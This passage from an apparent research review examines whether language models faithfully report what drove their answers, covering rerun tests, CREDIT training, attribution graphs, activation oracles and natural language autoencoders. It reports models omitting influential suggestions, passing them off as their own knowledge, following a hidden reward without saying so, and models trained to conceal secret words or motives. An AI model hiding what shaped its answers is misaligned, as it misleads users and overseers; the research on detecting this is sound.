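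Let a_s be the answer that the information s points to, a the model's answer with s present, and c the number of the four new answers that match a_s. Then s is

- influential if a matches a_s and c ≤ 1;
- non-influential if a does not match a_s, or c ≥ 3;
- unscored otherwise.

Suppose the customer adds "my neighbour says we are not covered", and the assistant answers "No". The insurer deletes the remark, leaves the passages in place, and runs the assistant four times:

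| "No" without the remark | The remark was | An accurate statement would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | Influential | Name the remark |
| 2 of 4 | Unscored | (The test doesn't count this case) |
| 4 of 4 | Non-influential | Leave the remark out |

In the last row, the assistant agrees with the neighbour but would have refused anyway, so the customer has two separate opinions. In the first row, the assistant only repeats the neighbour's opinion, perhaps with a citation of P2, so the customer has just one. The customer can't tell from the word "No" which of these happened.

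Four reruns are enough for clear cases but not for close ones. If the assistant would say "No" 10% of the time without the remark, the rule labels the remark influential about 95% of the time. If it would say "No" half the time, the rule labels the remark influential in 31% of tests and non-influential in 31%, and leaves 38% unscored. Close cases were uncommon in the experiments. Zhou and colleagues estimated that 97% to 98% of their labels would stay the same if they repeated the reruns.

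The definition covers only changes towards the answer that the information supports. The neighbour's remark would count as non-influential if it made the assistant switch from "No" to "Yes", or if it made the assistant more confident in a "No" it would have given anyway.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removal tests are unreliable for language models in general. Identical prompts can produce different outputs, trivial changes in wording can change an answer, and a model may answer from memory when the relevant text is missing. Repeating the test largely deals with the variation between identical prompts. To check for the effect of trivial changes, the insurer could replace the neighbour's remark with an irrelevant one of similar length and see whether the answer changes in the same way as when the remark is deleted. Answering from memory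 isn't a problem for this definition, because an answer the model would have given from memory anyway did not depend on the remark.

### Omissions and false attributions

A self-attribution can leave out information that was influential, which is an omission, or credit information that was not, which is a false attribution. Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential items named + share of non-influential items left out)

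Suppose the insurer tests 100 cases where a remark was influential and 100 where it was not. The assistant names the remark in 30 of the first group and wrongly names it in 20 of the second. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.30 + 0.80) = 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 it would get by guessing, by always naming the remark or by never naming it. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because influential remarks are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 remarks were influential, an assistant that never named one would be right 95% of the time.

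In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The prompt told the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The models therefore had a clear reason to mention the suggestion, unlike those in Young's experiment. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.66. Six of the eleven show the range:

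| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini did so more often, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini's statements are almost useless for telling whether a suggestion mattered, since it named suggestions that had no effect about as often as those that did.

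Suggestions rarely swayed these models. Wrong suggestions were influential in at most 5.9% of the trivia questions and 11.8% of the questions about misconceptions, so most statements of "none" were accurate. For Claude Opus 5.5, suggestions were influential in only 126 of about 3,400 responses. Users most need the information in those 126 cases, but the model's statement left out the suggestion in 90% of them.

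The results also varied with the source of the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations mentioned 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, but 92% of the influential answer keys in its hidden instructions. GPT-5's explanations mentioned none of the influential answer keys, but there were only eight. An insurer therefore can't assume that an assistant will disclose the influence of the insurer's instructions as often as that of customers' remarks.

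Explaining the task more precisely didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told three smaller open models to name only information without which their answer would have changed. On the main test set, Qwen3-8B's score improved from 0.49 to 0.56, while the other two models got slightly worse.

### Training the final statement

Models acknowledge hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and training a model to acknowledge them better in its reasoning does not necessarily carry over to its answers. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write in its reasoning that a suggestion was shaping its answer whenever the reruns showed this. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer. The training examples had kept the model's original final statements, many of which wrongly read "none", but excluding these statements from training left the final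 answer's score at 0.50.

They then developed CREDIT, which trains the final statement directly:

1. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer, and adds a "RELIED ON" line.
2. Four reruns without that information show whether it was influential.
3. A program rewrites only the "RELIED ON" line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the line reads "none".
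4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

No person has to label anything, because the labels come from the model's own answers. All four trained models scored higher than any of the frontier models, which had not received this training:

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Omissions after | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
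| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, training left Qwen3-8B at 0.50. The improvement therefore came from the labels rather than from practice at writing the line.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a trivial rule does nearly as well. A program that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model seldom arrives at someone's wrong suggestion on its own. But the customer learns nothing new from it, since anyone can see that the assistant and the neighbour agree. A more useful comparison covers only answers that match the suggestion, where the trivial rule scores 0.50. Training improved scores on these answers too, but by less than the main results suggest. The two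 Qwen3 models and the first DeepSeek model scored 0.74 to 0.82 after training, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 before. On the larger question set used for the frontier models, these three models scored 0.69 to 0.75 on such answers, while the frontier models scored 0.50 to 0.66.

### Remaining errors and limits of transfer

Across several types of information, the trained Qwen3-8B still made an error in about one response in six. Annotators examined 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model would have given the same answer without the information. For example, it answered that Monopoly has 32 houses in all four reruns without the user's suggestion, but wrote that it would not have given this answer without it. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer taken from the information provided as its own knowledge. When asked which character Patrick Duffy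 played in *Dallas*, it correctly answered Bobby Ewing in all four reruns. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing. Both kinds of error were more common when the model was unsure of the answer.

The training partly transferred to types of information it had not covered. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 with a tag that supposedly contained the verified answer, and from 0.68 to 0.79 with a user who claimed to be an expert. When the researchers reworded the tag and the claim, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. On an existing benchmark's longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

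Training failed mainly on notes in the hidden instructions, where the score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. That matters to the insurer because a standing instruction such as "refuse if in doubt" would also appear there. The model also had difficulty with two conflicting pieces of information. Training raised its score from 0.64 to 0.75, but when its answer depended on another AI's answer, it named that source less than a tenth of the time.

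Training a model on too few types of input can worsen its explanations of how other types affected its answer. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. If an insurer trained its assistant only on customers' remarks, the assistant's statements about policy passages and database lookups could get worse.

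Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, using questions with an inserted word. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether the word had changed the answer. The correlation between prediction and truth rose from near zero to about 0.55 for both models, but their explanations still failed to mention the influential words. The researchers then rewarded the models for mentioning the word in their explanations when it had changed the answer and leaving it out otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other.

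This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a model can detect an influence without disclosing it. Transfer was again weak. Training on inserted words helped one model slightly with inserted opinions, with a correlation of 0.18, but did not help the other. Cheah and colleagues also tested training on inserted opinions, but they report scores for the prediction training and the reward training that are identical to three decimal places. This looks like a reporting error, so the results for inserted words are a safer guide.

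### Whether models can explain themselves

The training results are evidence against the strongest reading of Sarkar's title, because a trained model's statement predicts much better than chance what would happen if someone removed the information. This doesn't show that the model inspects its own computation, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does. For answers that matched the suggestion, they found that a simple classifier could predict whether the suggestion had influenced the answer from the question and the suggestion alone, with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the trained model's statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement was informative, but an outsider could have worked out much of the same information.

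Untrained explanations also have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's judgement of a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

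gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, the gains were 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five of the models making predictions answered wrongly with the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It chose not to, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

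If the assistant blames the 30-day limit for its refusal, the insurer can check this with the earlier test of different lengths of absence.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They infer that models have some privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Would this change your answer?* They trained two models to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change their own answers. They also trained each model to make these predictions about the other, using the same data the other had been trained on. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

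The two results are compatible because only the outside models in the second study were trained on the behaviour of the model they were explaining. A model's explanations may also fit its later answers simply because the same parameters produce both, without any inspection of the original computation.

Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could. In another experiment, models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, but predict their own sampling temperature no better than other models' temperatures. *Introspective Coupling*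 (2026) presents evidence that when a model's behaviour changes during training, its descriptions of that behaviour can change to match, even though the training labels still describe the old behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models trained to describe activations describe their own better because no translation between formats is needed, and that this advantage comes from architecture and is not evidence of introspection.

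For the insurer, the form of the question probably matters more than whether the model introspects. Karvonen and colleagues' training improved models' yes-or-no predictions about specific edits, and the improvement carried over to hint tests that the training had not covered. Open-ended explanations, from models trained to write them, helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong. Training a model to answer "Would you have refused without the neighbour's remark?" is therefore more promising than training it to answer "Why did you refuse?"

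Sarkar suggests that an assistant without such training should display a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise recommend treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate. The customer could check those arguments against the policy but still wouldn't know whether the neighbour's remark had determined the answer.

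The insurer could find that out by running the assistant again. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a single rerun without the suggestion reproduced the labels from four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That estimate is optimistic because the single rerun was one of the four, but it is well above what any trained model achieved. Training a model can still be useful because the number of reruns grows with the number of items to check, and a customer who receives one reply usually can't rerun the assistant.

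## Tracing the computation inside the model

Rerunning the assistant can show that the neighbour's remark determined the answer, or that the answer switches between 29 and 31 days. Finding out how the model got from the message to "No" requires examining its activations, because models that compute in different ways can give the same answers in all the reruns anyone tries.

Researchers have three main ways to examine the computation inside a model. They can trace which features influenced which others and draw the result as an attribution graph, which suits someone who wants to know whether a particular step took place, such as a comparison of 40 with 30. They can train a second model to describe the activations in words, which is more useful when nobody knows yet what to look for. Or they can use a model designed from the start to tie its output to named concepts. This design gives exact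 figures, but only for the last stage of the computation and only in a model trained that way.

All three need access that commercial services don't usually give customers. The insurer would have to ask the model's developer for help or study an open model, which might compute the same answer in a different way.

### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to label because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore build a replacement model, as Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. Each layer of the original model has attention and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network that produces nearly the same output from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They then run the prompt and fix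 the attention patterns at their values from that run. With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is linear, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution to the second.

Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, write the weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t as

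A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is its effective weight, meaning how strongly each unit of that activation affects the target in this prompt. Suppose a feature for the length of the customer's absence has an activation of 2.0, and its effective weight on a feature for "over the limit" is 0.4. The edge between them is 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) The target can be another feature or the logit of a possible next token, so a chain of edges can lead from the customer's words to "No".

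Even a short prompt activates far too many features to draw, so the software prunes the graph. In *ADAG*, a system for describing such graphs automatically, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add up the five highest logits and drop every internal node that contributes less than 0.5% of the total. This makes the graph readable but can hide many weak influences. For example, a hundred features that each contribute 0.4% would all be dropped, although together they contribute 40%.

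### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers published attribution graphs of its Claude models in 2025. They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed two steps, in which the model first derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. A model could also answer "Austin" without these steps, because Dallas and Austin often occur together in its training data.

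A graph like this comes from a simplified copy of the model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers can confirm it by changing the relevant activations in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When they set a group of neurons for the capital-city step to zero, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. This is good evidence for the two steps, because with the second disabled, the model gave the result of the first.

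When they instead disabled the neurons linking Dallas to Texas, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. This also fits the graph, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer. Either other neurons also carried the information that the state was Texas, or the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

### What a graph would have to show for the insurer

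For the customer's question, a graph would have to show that the model compared 40 with 30. Edges leading from both numbers towards "No" aren't enough, because a feature that responds to any mention of days would produce the same edges. If the model is comparing the numbers, a longer absence should make the "over the limit" feature more active, and a higher limit should make it less active.

In an idealised version, each number's activation is a twentieth of its days, the effective weights are 0.4 for the absence and −0.4 for the limit, and the feature is active when the total is above zero:

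| Days away | Limit | Edge from the absence | Edge from the limit | Total | "Over the limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Active |
| 20 | 30 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Inactive |
| 40 | 45 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Inactive |

A real model may handle numbers less neatly, perhaps with many features that each cover a range. But some part of the graph would have to behave like the last column and have a strong edge to "No". Researchers could test this by replacing the activations for "40" with those from a run in which the customer was away for 20 days. If that part switched off and "No" became unlikely, the comparison probably determined the answer. If "No" stayed likely, the model may have made the comparison without using it.

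*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) includes a case in which a graph showed information that a model had processed but not used. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output, but a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed it. This second feature came from an answer the model had computed while processing the question. Similarly, an active feature for the 30-day limit at P2 would prove only that the model had processed P2. The insurer would need to compare that feature's edges with those from P4 and from features that don't depend on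 any passage.

### What the graphs leave out

A transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP's output exactly, so researchers add error terms to make the replacement model match the original on a given prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an MLP contributes 5.0 to the logit for "No" and the features account for 3.5. The error term contributes the other 1.5 and appears in the graph as a node that nobody can describe. If the comparison of 40 with 30 took place inside that node, the graph would be missing the step the insurer most wanted to find.

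The transcoder may also produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP's. The graph would then accurately describe the transcoder but not the original model. This can happen even when the error term is small, but interventions on the original model can rule it out.

The method also leaves attention unexplained. Because it fixes the attention patterns, the graph can show that the number 30 moved from P2 to the end of the prompt, but not why attention selected that number. If the prompt had also contained P5, the inspection exception, the insurer would want to know why the model used the 30-day limit instead of the 60-day one. That would depend largely on the comparisons of queries and keys that the method takes as given.

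### Query circuits

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, avoid error terms by working within the original model. Their nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is a connection through which one node's output reaches a later one. To score an edge, they replace the value passing along it with the value from a corrupted version of the question that lacks the key fact, and estimate how much the answer changes. Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 such edges. Testing each one would take too long, so they use integrated gradients to approximate all the effects at once.

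They keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and measure how closely it reproduces the full model's answer:

score = 1 − min( |full − circuit| / |full − corrupted|, 1 )

For multiple-choice questions, each term is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Suppose the full model scores 0.9, the model on the corrupted question scores 0.1, and the circuit scores 0.58. The circuit then recovers about 60% of the model's performance, since 1 − (0.9 − 0.58)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6.

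The first circuits needed about 200,000 edges, over half the model's total. Wu and Barez then noticed that a circuit built from a paraphrase sometimes reproduced the answer to the original question better than the question's own circuit did. They generated nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the best. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, these circuits recovered about 60% of performance on average across questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

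The result is impressive, but it depends partly on selection, because Wu and Barez report the same score they use to pick the winner. Around 40% of performance is still missing. The 5,000 unlabelled edges are also no easier to read than the parameters, so someone who wanted concepts would still have to break the activations down into features, a step Wu and Barez treat as optional.

Their paraphrases also show that several circuits can fit one behaviour. They built 500-edge circuits from different versions of one question, along with a general circuit for that type of question. Only 66 edges appeared in all of them. Wu and Barez interpret these edges as the core of a common mechanism, which is plausible, but most of any one circuit then depends on which paraphrase produced it. In the insurer's case, one circuit might carry the limit from P2 and another from P4, and both would reproduce the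 "No". A high score would confirm that a circuit is sufficient for the answer, but not that the model needs it.

### Describing graphs automatically

Tracing is also laborious. Someone has to work out what each node does, usually by looking through texts on which it is active, and then group nodes with similar roles. An insurer could not do this for every disputed claim.

ADAG automates both jobs. For each neuron, it computes which input tokens contributed to its activation and which output tokens the neuron made more or less likely. It groups neurons with similar input and output profiles and has a language model write a description of each group. Another model then predicts the group's profile from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

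Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups of neurons from the Dallas example. The scores were about equal for inputs, 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison slightly favors the language model, because it wrote twenty descriptions of each group and the software kept the best one. But twenty descriptions from a model would cost an insurer much less than one from an expert.

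They also applied ADAG to a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry, and has forgotten which of five pills to take next. In their reruns, the model gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Disabling 13 neurons that ADAG had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies were incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%.

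The label for that second group was "ridiculous-to-introductory", and hardly anyone could have predicted its effect from that. A third group was labeled "urgent medication reminders", and disabling it stopped the harmful advice completely. Arora and colleagues concluded that this group probably supports following instructions in general. Automatic labels are therefore a good way to choose which groups to test, but the tests are still necessary.

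### Detecting bad answers from the shape of a graph

A program can learn to classify graphs if reading them takes too much work. Guo and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama-3 8B on each of three sets of questions with retrieved passages. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections, and less influence concentrated in a single node. A classifier trained on such properties detected wrong answers about 11.5% more accurately than the model did when asked to judge its own answers.

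That comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model had been given none. More importantly for the insurer, Guo and colleagues count an answer as faithful when it is correct, so their classifier was not trained to detect a correct "No" that came from memory but cites P2.

They did find some evidence that the patterns contribute to errors. Incorrect answers tended to involve less processing of the question and earlier reliance on the passages. When they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened early attention to the passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with relevant and irrelevant passages mixed together.

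Shen and colleagues use graphs to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect the model's computation. Their program traces a small graph for each sentence of the reasoning and compares the sequence of graphs with the model's hidden states for the same sentences. A large mismatch suggests the reasoning is unfaithful. On four sets of questions, the program classified 69% to 78% of the reasoning correctly, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that used only the text.

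However, the correct labels came from people who looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Nobody knew what the model had computed. The program may therefore have partly learned to imitate those people's judgements, and it could miss unfaithful reasoning that looks fine to a person. Reading a provisional answer from successive layers is a more direct way to find when a model settled on its answer.

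### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. For example, someone could give it the activations from just before the assistant wrote "No" and ask, "Has the customer been away for too long?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. In an early layer, the software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

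h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Rescaling v to the same length as h keeps the added activation on a scale the oracle can handle. The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations.

Three of the four main tests used models that other researchers had trained to conceal something. In all three, the oracles beat earlier methods based on the model's internals. In one, a model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those earlier methods. The fourth test was to identify what extra training had taught a model, such as giving risky financial advice, and the oracles did about as well as an earlier method. The oracles achieved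 these results without having trained on activations from models with such extra training.

But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The oracle can also reason for itself. If the activations contain the numbers 40 and 30, it could compare them and report that the absence exceeds the limit, even if the assistant never made the comparison. The report would then be misleading as an explanation of the "No", even though it correctly described what the activations contain.

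A related approach trains explainers on a model's own computations. Li and others, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, trained models to describe their own features and the effects of swapping activations. These explainers did better on their own computations than on those of other models. An advantage of this approach is that experiments on the model provide the correct answers about swaps. But a trained explainer only predicts these results, and anyone with access to the activations can get them directly by running the experiments.

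### Calibration and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured how serious this is, with four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters and twenty secret words. They compared ways of getting an answer and a confidence from the oracle. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones:

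| How the oracle answers | Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own words | A number the oracle writes | 22% to 43% | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| In its own words, twenty times | How often the answers agree | 22% to 43% | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| From a list of all twenty words | The probability of each word | 53% to 65% | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless, and one of them wrote "100" almost every time. Listing the candidates helped a great deal because most wrong free-text answers were generic words like "secret" or "password" that weren't among the twenty candidates. Torrielli and colleagues also cite a study by Jakkli and others in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

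An insurer's investigators could apply this by giving the oracle a short list of possible reasons for the refusal, such as the length of the absence, the type of damage or the payment record. The list has to include the real reason, because otherwise the oracle will choose a wrong one, possibly with high confidence.

Oracles can also be worse at revealing information when they are trained on models that hide it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding the same word. The differences were smaller when the models had learned to refuse all questions about the hidden word.

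A simple classifier could still identify the missing word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle failed to turn that information into an answer. A plausible reason is that the word appeared in all the oracle's training examples, so it never helped to distinguish one answer from another. If so, an oracle trained on the insurer's assistant might overlook a standing instruction such as "refuse if in doubt", which appears in every conversation.

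### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published a different way to put activations into words in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, has only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

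loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the same information. Unlike an oracle, the verbaliser needs no question and no labelled answers, so it can bring up something nobody had thought to ask about.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

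FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the FVE would be 0.7. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some pairs of models got better at reconstructing activations while the text turned into gibberish. The researchers therefore began by training both models on ordinary summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalised large departures from that style. To check for hidden codes, they also paraphrased the explanations, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

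### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations to test whether they were related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, then added a scaled version of the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's real activation at that point.

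When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An edit full of the word "mouse" might also make that word more likely in any context, which would be a simpler explanation of the result.

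A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number while the hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. The new word was not a possible answer, so the edit seems to have affected something earlier in the computation. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

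### Invented details

The main failure of these explanations is invented details. In the couplet example, the explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. False claims about the text were frequent and didn't become rarer during training. They were usually related to the subject, such as the name of a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general.

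Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. These checks all concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the prompt, but there is no similar reference for checking claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser, like an oracle, may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

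The explanations have still proved useful as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated reply, and the researchers then found such examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which automated investigators tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the model's training data, the investigators succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

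The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. The insurer's prompt is short enough to cover in full. If the explanations just before "No" repeatedly mentioned an absence beyond the limit, researchers could change "beyond" to "within" and see whether the answer became "Yes". If it did, that would be much better evidence than the explanations themselves, though it still wouldn't show how the model had worked out that the absence was too long.

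### Steerling-8B

The third route is to build the explanation into the model. Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that Madsen and colleagues describe, has a concept layer between its main network and its output. This layer expresses the final hidden state as a weighted sum of concept vectors, drawn from about 33,000 concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't cover:

h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + r

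Here e₁ is the vector for the first concept, c₁ is how active that concept is, and r is the remainder. Since the logit of a token y is h · W_y, it splits up in the same way:

logit(y) = c₁(e₁ · W_y) + c₂(e₂ · W_y) + … + r · W_y

Steerling-8B computes its output from the same quantities used to explain it, so the explanation involves no approximation. If the logit for "No" was 3.0, for example, 1.6 might come from a concept for exceeded time limits, 0.9 from one for insurance exclusions, and 0.5 from the remainder (these numbers are again invented). Setting a concept to zero changes the logit by exactly the reported amount, as long as the rest of the sum stays the same. A transcoder, by contrast, imitates a finished model and leaves an error to account for.

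Guide Labs reports that its model's benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that a model can have such a layer without performing much worse. Measuring how much the layer reduces performance would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacks the layer and was trained with the same amount of computation.

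The explanation is also exact only from the concept layer onward. An ordinary network before that layer determines how active each concept is. The concept for exceeded time limits might be active because the model compared 40 with 30, or because "away" occurred near "burst". Its name could also be misleading if the concept responds to texts unrelated to time limits as well. In this case, the concept layer leaves unexplained the step that the insurer cares about most.

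An insurer that used Steerling-8B could at least investigate that step without drawing a graph. It could submit the message with 20, 29, 31 and 40 days and record how active the concept was each time. A jump between 29 and 31 would suggest that the concept tracks the limit, and the decomposition would show exactly how much that jump added to the logit for "No". But the result would apply only to Steerling-8B. To get such explanations for its own customers, the insurer would have to replace the commercial model behind its assistant with an 8-billion-parameter model, which would probably make more mistakes about the policies.

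## Finding when the answer was settled

A model's answer can settle through two different processes, which need separate tests. Its prediction for a single token develops from layer to layer, and the answer it would give if it had to stop reasoning develops from sentence to sentence as it writes.

### The logit lens

Each layer of a Transformer adds an update to the activation at a given position:

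h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation entering layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is the update. After the last layer, the model rescales the result, an operation called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which contains the learned numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies this final step to an earlier activation:

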